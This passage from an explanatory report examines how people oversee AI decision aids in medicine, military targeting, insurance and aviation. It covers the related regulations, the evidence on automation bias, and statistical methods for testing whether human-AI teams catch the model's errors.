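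Researchers also disagree about whether the lumberjack effect exists outside the laboratory. Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, looked for it among expert operators in a full-scale nuclear power plant simulator. They varied how much of a test procedure was automated and found that performance during a failure was no worse with more automation. They concluded that the idea is of little use to designers of complex systems.

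Wickens and colleagues reply that a valve failed while the automated system kept working. A system that helps operators deal with faults might well improve their response to a broken valve, but this doesn't show how they would cope if the system itself failed. The reply is convincing on that point, but it doesn't supply the missing evidence, and Wickens and colleagues accept that nobody has settled whether the effect applies to complex real work.

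### Options, silence, speed and stopping

Whoever decides which options appear on the screen controls part of the decision. Sterz and colleagues describe a method called conformal prediction, in which a model produces a list of answers that contains the right one with a chosen probability, such as 95%. If the list has one answer, the system uses it automatically, and if it has several, a person picks one. On some tasks, people are more accurate when they can't choose anything outside the list. But at 95%, a system that handles 2,000 cases a day will produce about 100 lists a day without the right answer, and the person can't correct any of them. In safety-critical work, the person should at least be able to reject the whole list, even if this reduces the average gain in accuracy.

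Designers must also decide what happens if nobody responds. In the earlier example, reviewers had time for 480 full reviews a day. If the system acts unless someone objects, the other 1,520 recommendations take effect unchecked. If it waits for approval, 1,520 cases join the queue every day. Let $q$ be the share of recommendations that are right, $K_{\text{wrong}}$ the harm from a wrong action and $K_{\text{delay}}$ the harm from waiting. If the review would catch every mistake, waiting is better when

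$$K_{\text{delay}} < (1-q)\,K_{\text{wrong}}$$

If a system is 95% accurate, it is better to wait when a wrong action would be more than 20 times as harmful as the delay. A mistaken air strike would usually be that much worse than a delayed one, but a false sepsis alert might not be.

A system that acts unless someone objects does not necessarily make people passive. Manzey and colleagues summarise an experiment by Lorenz and colleagues in which one aid carried out repairs automatically unless the operator vetoed them. Operators using it spent more time checking its diagnoses than those who only received recommendations, and they coped better when it failed completely. The result is hard to interpret because the veto had a time limit and the operators may have improved with practice.

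Sterz and colleagues suggest letting the overseer slow the system down. This is worth doing when cases arrive faster than people can review them, before any irreversible action, or when waiting will bring new evidence, as it probably would have for the Patriot crew. Slowing every case equally would waste time on easy ones and leave less for the rest.

Finally, somebody needs the power to stop the whole system as well as to reject a single recommendation. That person needs performance figures from many cases, because one bad recommendation may be an isolated mistake. Stopping it must also leave things in a safe state. When the autopilot on Air France 447 disconnected, the crew had to take over a difficult task they weren't ready for.

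### What three sets of rules require

Legislators and military officials have turned some of these conditions into rules.

| Rule | What it requires beyond a signature | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, on high-risk systems | The design must let overseers understand the system's limits, interpret and override its output, and stop it safely | Which measures are "appropriate and proportionate" in a given case |
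| The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 on autonomous weapons (2023 version) | Realistic testing, trained operators, and senior review of most new kinds of autonomous weapon | What counts as an "appropriate" level of human judgement |
| Arizona's 2025 law on health insurance denials | A medical director must review each denial based on medical necessity and use independent medical judgement | How long the review must take and what it must examine |

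The EU's rules are the broadest. Article 26 adds that organisations using a high-risk system must give overseers the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Sterz and colleagues find that the Act covers causal power and epistemic access fairly well but contains little about intentions. They criticise Article 14 for mixing a very specific requirement for a stop button with a vague one for proper understanding. They also object that it covers the system's output but not its input. An overseer who can't see that an input is seven years old may have no reason to doubt the output.

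The EU has postponed these duties until December 2027 for listed uses such as recruitment and policing, and until August 2028 for AI built into certain regulated products. Courts will have to decide what "effective" oversight means, and Sterz and colleagues offer their four conditions as a definition.

The American directive requires that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It doesn't require a person to approve each target. Much of the control comes from testing, training and limits set beforehand, which makes the directive similar to Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's account. However, the directive is about weapons and doesn't clearly cover planning software such as Maven, which can influence a decision to attack long before anyone fires.

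Arizona's law is the narrowest of the three and in some ways the most practical. It requires a doctor to review denials but not approvals, which focuses effort where a mistake could leave a patient without treatment. The medical director also can't rely solely on someone else's recommendation. If 200 of the 2,000 daily recommendations are denials, ten doctors have 24 minutes for each, instead of the 2.4 they would have if they reviewed everything. But none of the three rules sets a minimum review time, so an insurer could employ one doctor for all 200 denials, which would again leave 2.4 minutes for each.

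### Should a person have the final say?

Ben Green, who studies governments' use of algorithms, argues that rules like these can do harm. In 2022 he examined 41 policies that call for human oversight and compared them with the evidence on whether people can provide it. He concluded that people mostly can't do what the policies expect of them. He argues that promising oversight anyway makes it easier for a government to adopt a flawed system and draws attention away from the officials who chose it. Green would require an agency to justify using the algorithm at all, and to produce evidence that people can oversee it, before relying on human oversight as a safeguard.

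Sterz and colleagues accept much of the evidence but object to dismissing oversight before anyone has defined what would make it effective. They point out that people do sometimes catch automated errors, as the Allegheny County workers did. They and Green agree that having a person present is not enough. Green's argument shows that having a reviewer is a poor reason to approve a flawed system, but it doesn't show that the system would do less harm without one.

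The reviewer may suffer too. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish compares people in this position to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In her "moral crumple zone", the nearest human operator takes the blame, which protects the system and the company behind it. On Sterz and colleagues' account, blaming the operator is often morally mistaken as well as unkind, because a person who lacked the power, knowledge or self-control to prevent the harm wasn't morally responsible for it. They warn that legal responsibility may follow different rules. The managers who set each reviewer's caseload may be more responsible than the reviewer.

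Other critics object to giving people the final say at all. If a model is consistently more accurate than the people checking it, letting them overrule it will usually add mistakes. Nine in ten of the bail judges studied by Angelova and colleagues did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it. Organisations often adopt these systems because people make mistakes, so it is odd to put the same people in charge of correcting the systems. Anyone harmed by a mistaken override also has as much reason to complain as if the model had made the mistake.

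This argument is strong for cases like those where the model has performed well, but a model can be better than a person on average and much worse on unfamiliar cases. Suppose that 980 of 1,000 cases are ordinary and 20 are unusual. The model is right on 99% of the ordinary cases and 25% of the unusual ones, while a person is right on 90% of the ordinary cases and 70% of the unusual ones. Always following the model gives about 25 mistakes. If the person takes over only the 20 unusual cases, the total falls to about 16.

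The person has to recognise which cases are unusual, but not perfectly. Taking over the unusual cases prevents 9 mistakes. Each ordinary case that the person takes over by accident adds 0.09 of a mistake on average, because their error rate is 10% and the model's is 1%. They could therefore take over 100 ordinary cases, or about one in ten, before losing the whole benefit. A judge who overrides the algorithm in a third of ordinary cases would do more harm than good, even if they decide the unusual ones well.

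Accountability is a weaker reason for giving a person the final say on every case. Someone should have to explain and answer for each decision, but that could be the person who chose the system, set its limits and decided to keep using it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's tracing condition allows for this. Requiring a hurried reviewer to sign each decision may weaken accountability, because everyone else can then blame the reviewer.

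People affected by a decision may also have a claim to be heard by a human, however accurate the model is. A defendant may want to tell a judge something that no database contains, and a patient may want to challenge the reason for a denial. EU data protection law already restricts decisions based solely on automated processing. An organisation could respect this claim by letting the model decide routine cases and giving everyone a chance to appeal to a person with the time and power to change the result. But some people won't know they can appeal or will be too ill to do so, and no appeal can undo a missile strike. When a mistake would be irreversible, the chance to object has to come before the system acts.

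## How should a human-machine team be tested before it is relied on?

Only a test can show whether someone given the final say by law or by a job description will use it well. Asking users whether a system helps them can't replace that test. *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (Morey, Rayo and Woods, 2025) cites a trial by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI, in which software developers took 19% longer with AI tools but believed they had finished 20% faster.

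### Nurses with good and bad advice

Morey, Rayo and Woods, engineers at Ohio State University, ran a much larger test than most in this field, published in *npj Digital Medicine* in June 2025. In it, 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses each judged ten historical intensive-care cases as if monitoring the patients remotely. Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025) says that every case displayed the patient's details, vital signs and lab results. Some cases also showed an AI's estimate of how likely the patient was to need emergency care, AI annotations marking the relevant data, or both.

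Participants rated their concern for each patient from 0 to 10. They did well if they gave high ratings to the emergency patients and low ratings to the others. Compared with working without AI, they performed 53% to 67% better when the AI's predictions were most correct and 96% to 120% worse when the predictions were most misleading.

These are percentages of the participants' unaided performance, not percentage points of accuracy. A share of right answers can't fall by more than 100%, so the measure must be able to drop below zero. The researchers' article doesn't give the formula, but the gap between the ratings for emergency patients and for other patients would fit, because it can be negative. If unaided nurses average 7 for emergencies and 3 for the rest, the gap is 4. A 60% improvement widens it to 6.4. A 96% decline leaves almost no gap, so the ratings barely distinguish the two groups.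 A 120% decline makes the gap −0.8, which means the nurses worry more about the non-emergency patients. That fits the researchers' report that misled nurses consistently mistook emergencies for non-emergencies and vice versa.

The AI did badly on some cases that nurses handled easily on their own, so the two could have complemented each other, but the nurses lost their advantage once they saw the AI's prediction. When the prediction was wrong, annotations that didn't support it hardly helped. Rayo said that the prediction, which the screen showed as a solid red bar, "swept everything else away".

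Most of the participants were undergraduates, and none could go to the patient's bedside. Ohio State University reports that the number of participants gives the researchers high confidence in their findings. The sample size makes the results precise for these ten cases, but the results are much weaker evidence of how nurses would respond to a different set of misleading predictions. Morey and colleagues also conclude that the AI changed how the nurses thought, and that the nurses weren't making less effort or knowingly leaving the decision to the AI. Ratings of concern are weaker evidence for this conclusion than for the gains and losses.

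An average would have hidden the danger. The midpoints of the ranges are a 60% gain when the AI is fully right and a 108% loss when it is badly misleading. If the AI were fully right in 95 cases out of 100 and badly misleading in the other five, and unaided performance were the same on both kinds of case, average performance would still be about 52% better with the AI than without it.

Morey, Rayo and Woods developed Joint Activity Testing, which measures people and the AI together on increasingly difficult cases, chosen so that the AI does well on some, poorly on others and somewhere between on the rest. Ohio State University's *Setting New Standards for Human–AI Teaming in Safety-Critical Settings* (2025) presents joint measurement and this range of AI performance as minimum requirements for deployment. The three researchers aren't neutral judges of their own method, and they acknowledge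 that it is slow, expensive and requires expertise. But the reasons for including cases where the AI gives bad advice don't depend on using this particular method.

### A protocol

The table combines their requirements with precautions that earlier studies suggest.

| Part of the test | What to do | What could go wrong otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison | Have similar staff judge the same cases with and without AI, assigned at random, and score the AI alone | The team beats unaided staff, and nobody notices that it does worse than the AI |
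| Unaided work | Allow the reference works and colleagues that staff can consult now | The AI gets credit for help that a search engine could have given |
| Users and conditions | Recruit the people who will use the system, and give them their usual queue, interruptions and deadlines | Volunteers with one case and plenty of time catch mistakes that busy staff would miss |
| Quality of advice | Report results separately for good, mediocre and wrong advice | Frequent small gains hide rare, severe failures |
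| Harm | Agree beforehand how serious each possible mistake would be | Staff catch many trivial errors and miss the dangerous ones |
| Skill | Test staff without AI before they start using it and again months later, alongside staff who haven't used it | Assisted results improve while unaided skill declines |

Asking people for an answer before showing them the advice would reveal the reliance patterns, but it also makes them think first. If the hospital plans to show the advice immediately, the researchers would be testing a different design from the one it will use. They can avoid this by using a separate unaided group, but then they can't tell which individuals changed their minds.

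The harm scale matters because a catch rate treats all errors alike. Suppose a model makes 18 minor errors and two that could kill. Staff who catch 15 of the minor errors but miss both of the potentially fatal ones still have a catch rate of 75%. The outcome measure can mislead too. *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Prescribing in Opioid Use Disorder Care* warns that a fall in prescriptions may look safe when it means that patients are going without treatment they need.

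Testing for lost skill takes more cases than a manager might expect. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in unaided accuracy from 80% to 74%, a hospital needs roughly 770 unaided readings before the system arrives and another 770 afterwards. With 20 doctors, each would read about 39 cases each time, which is feasible if the hospital plans for it in advance.

### How many mistakes a test needs

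The more accurate a model is, the harder it is to test whether people can correct it. Suppose a model errs in 2% of cases and a hospital tests the team on 1,000. Only 20 cases test correction. If staff catch ten, the 95% margin of error around that 50% is

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{20}} \approx 0.22$$

or 22 percentage points, so the true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from 28% to 72%. A perfect score wouldn't settle the matter either. Staff who miss one error in seven would still catch all 20 about 5% of the time.

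| Model errors in the test | Cases needed if the model errs in 2% | Margin around a 50% catch rate |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1,000 | 22 points |
| 100 | 5,000 | 10 points |
| 400 | 20,000 | 5 points |

Comparing two designs is even harder. If staff catch 50% of errors with one design and 70% with the other, a test needs about 93 errors per design to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If 2% of cases contain an error, that means about 4,650 cases per design.

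Giving the same cases to more people helps only up to a point. If 30 doctors judge the same 20 errors, the hospital has 600 judgements, and the margin would be 4 points if they were all independent. But some errors fool nearly everyone. With $m$ doctors judging each of $n$ errors, and a correlation $\rho$ between two doctors' results on the same error, the effective number of judgements is

$$\frac{nm}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

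With a correlation of 0.2, the 600 judgements provide about as much information as 88 independent ones, and the margin is 10 points. Using 300 doctors barely reduces that margin. This is why the nursing study's 462 participants can't make up for having only ten cases.

The obvious remedy is to add more errors. If the hospital picks cases so that the AI is wrong on 200 of the 1,000, the margin falls to 7 points. It can then correct the overall accuracy for the artificial mix:

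$$\text{Accuracy in use} = 0.98 \times \text{accuracy with right advice} + 0.02 \times \text{accuracy with wrong advice}$$

If staff decide correctly 95% of the time when the advice is right and 50% of the time when it is wrong, they score 86% in the test but about 94% at the real error rate.

The formula can't correct for a change in how people behave. Staff in this test meet an error every five cases instead of every 50, so they have more reason to check. People check an aid less if they have never seen it fail, as Manzey and colleagues reported, so a test full of errors will probably overestimate how many staff catch in normal use. (More errors don't guarantee more suspicion, since few participants in the heart-sound trial mentioned that the AI was failing.)

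The hospital could instead give 100 doctors 50 cases each, including one error that differs for each doctor. That produces 100 errors at the real rate, and no doctor is warned by a recent failure. It also takes 5,000 readings, or 250 hours at three minutes each. To save time, the hospital could test most staff with added errors and a smaller group at the real rate. If the smaller group catches a clearly smaller share of errors, the hospital knows not to trust the higher catch rate from the test with added errors.

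### Telling poor advice from poor use of it

When a human-machine team performs worse than hoped, the AI's advice may have contained little useful information, or people may have used it badly. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, distinguish these causes by comparing real users with an ideal one. The ideal user sees the case, the person's answer and the AI's answer, knows how likely each answer is to be right given that information, and chooses the one more likely to be right.

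Under this standard, someone who follows advice with a 90% chance of being right has decided well, even if the advice turns out to be wrong. An error counts as small if the person's answer and the AI's were almost equally likely to be right.

Suppose a doctor and an AI judge 100 scans for a disease. Both are right on 66, both are wrong on four, and they disagree on 30. Of those 30 scans, 20 are sharp and the AI is right on 16 of them. The other ten are blurred and the AI is right on only two.

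| Who decides | Right out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Always the doctor | 78 |
| Always the AI | 84 |
| Ideal user, who follows the AI on sharp scans and the doctor on blurred ones | 90 |
| Ideal user limited to following the AI in 10 of the 30 disagreements | 84 |
| Real doctors, who also follow the AI in 10 | 81 |

The most that good use of the advice can add is six points, the difference between 90 and the AI's 84. The real doctors fall nine points short of the ideal. Six of those points come from following the AI too seldom, and the other three from following it on the wrong scans. In the paper's notation, $R$ is the ideal user's score, $R_\varnothing$ the better of the two fixed policies, $R^m$ the limited ideal user's score and $B$ the real users' score:

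$$\text{Reliance loss} = \frac{R - R^m}{R - R_\varnothing} \qquad \text{Discrimination loss} = \frac{R^m - B}{R - R_\varnothing}$$

Here the losses are 100% and 50% of the possible gain. Suppose instead that the AI is right in 60% of disagreements whether the scan is sharp or blurred. If nothing else on the scan helps show who is right, even an ideal user can do no better than always follow the AI, so training cannot help the doctors beat it.

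Guo and colleagues applied this to three published experiments. In one, where people looked for fake hotel reviews, the ideal user barely beat the AI alone, so the experiment could hardly have produced complementarity. In Bansal, Wu and colleagues' study of explanations, which used law-school questions, people followed the AI somewhat too often, as the original researchers had suspected. But this accounted for little of their loss, most of which came from following the AI on the wrong questions. In an experiment on predicting rearrest, people who answered before seeing the AI's advice came closer to relying on it the right amount, but were slightly worse at choosing when to rely on it.

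The main estimates set a very high standard because almost every case in these experiments was unique and the ideal user learned from the same answers used to score it. This amounts to choosing perfectly in hindsight. A more cautious method that groups similar cases led to the same conclusions. The framework covers only a choice between the person's answer and the AI's, so it doesn't suit a doctor who might choose a third answer.

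A hospital can do part of this analysis before it pays for a trial with users. *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2025) estimates how much an ideal user could gain from the AI's advice beyond the information already in people's own decisions. The estimate requires only past unaided decisions, the AI's output on the same cases and the true answers. In an experiment with online workers, a model that scored higher on this measure improved people's decisions more. A very accurate model can still score low because, as *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) points out, a model may improve by getting better at what an expert already knows.

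### Making team tests routine

Haupt and Brynjolfsson (2025), in *AI Should Not Be An Imitation Game*, want AI researchers to make much more use of "centaur evaluations", in which a person and an AI solve a task together. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI should not be an imitation game* explains that each evaluation has to specify who takes part and with what training, what they and the model can see and do, and how to score the result. The score is a function of two inputs,

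$$Y = f(K, L)$$

where $K$ is the computing budget and $L$ the minutes of human time. Setting either to zero gives the AI-alone or unaided result.

Test results are more useful if they include human time, which most of the experiments so far left out. Suppose a team is right on 85% of cases with one minute of human time per case, 90% with two and 91% with four. The second minute adds five points, and the next two add one point between them. A manager could use figures like these to decide how many reviewers to hire, preferably along with separate figures for cases where the AI is wrong.

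Some details of the proposal are less convincing for safety-critical work. It would allow competitions in which entrants bring their own human participant, so the results would partly rank the participants instead of the models. Crowd workers are also poor stand-ins for intensive-care nurses. The Stanford team is still preparing its own evaluations.

The main objection to all such testing is its cost. To limit it, Kulveit and colleagues propose that developers screen every model with ordinary benchmarks, try out designs on simulated users, and save real participants mainly for systems close to deployment. They accept that simulated users probably understate fatigue and cognitive biases. A test for over-reliance has to capture both of these among its main targets, so simulated users could easily make a dangerous design look safe. In Bean's study of medical chatbots, simulated users did better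 than real ones.

### What regulators ask for

In June 2026, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) issued final guidance on human factors, which concern how people use a device and the mistakes they make with it. According to FDA Law Blog's *FDA Issues Final Guidance for Content of Human Factors Information* (2026), whether a manufacturer should submit results from tests with users depends on the interface's history, its complexity and how well existing safeguards control its risks. The FDA recommends that manufacturers keep human-factors information even if they don't submit it.

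A separate FDA draft from January 2025 covers AI devices. Henry and Forton (2026), in *FDA's Human Factors Expectations for AI-Enabled Software Functions*, discuss the draft's advice on usability for the "Human-AI Team", including interface design and validation testing. This advice is closer to what a hospital needs, but a usability test may show only that nurses notice and understand a warning, not whether they would reject a wrong one. Few authorised AI devices have been through a randomised trial that could show this.

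Some decision support falls outside these rules. Danzis and Dworkin (2026), in *What FDA Guidance Means for the Future of Health Software*, explain that under the FDA's 2022 guidance, software for health professionals could avoid being classed as a device only if it offered a list of options. The agency revised its treatment of single recommendations in 2026, so a hospital should check the current status of any tool it buys. Hekler and Buettner cite the Epic Sepsis Model, which hospitals used without any premarket review. Critics say it performed poorly outside its original setting and produced too many alerts.

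The EU's AI Act requires a high-risk system to be assessed before it goes on sale and to come with instructions that state its limits and how well it performs for particular groups of patients. Morey and colleagues object that Article 14, on human oversight, doesn't address how a system changes the overseer's decisions.

EASA, the EU's aviation safety agency, has proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI. According to Unmanned Airspace, they cover AI that assists people and AI that works in a team with them, and include guidance on human factors. EASA planned a second proposal in 2026 to apply the specifications to particular areas of aviation. EASA still presented the first as a proposal in a paper for a conference of aviation authorities in September 2026 (EASA, 2026), so airlines and manufacturers don't yet have to meet the specifications.

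### Testing again after an update

A team's test result applies only to the version of the model used in the test. In the earlier example of hospital readmissions, a more accurate update made the team perform worse because the new version's errors were on patients the doctor no longer checked.

American rules make some updates easier to release. *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025) explains that a manufacturer can describe future changes in a predetermined change control plan and, if the FDA accepts the plan, make them without a new application for each one. Other changes can still require a new application. According to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices*, the plan includes performance requirements, and approved devices must remain safe and effective. If those requirements concern only the software's accuracy,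 an update could meet them without any test of how well people make decisions with it.

The human-factors guidance offers a better principle, which is to require "objective evidence that the risk controls remain effective" (quoted in RAPS's *FDA provides additional examples, clarity in human factors guidance*). If the control is a doctor meant to catch the model's mistakes, the evidence has to include tests of doctors using the new version.

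A new version of the model can be tested without repeating the whole trial. The developer can run both versions on the stored test cases with little effort and list the errors that only the new one makes. Staff then judge those cases, mixed with enough ordinary ones that the errors don't stand out. The hospital should also repeat the test if the interface, the displayed confidence or the kind of patient changes. It can do this only if it knows which version produced each recommendation. Reporting standards for clinical trials of AI, such as CONSORT-AI, already emphasise recording the version.

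Morey and colleagues warn that any test will miss some weaknesses and that a fix can introduce new ones, so a system may still fail after the developer has fixed every failure the testers found. They would put more of the effort into helping staff recognise and recover from failures that nobody predicted. A hospital can check whether they can do this by keeping some of the model's errors out of staff training and using them only in the test.
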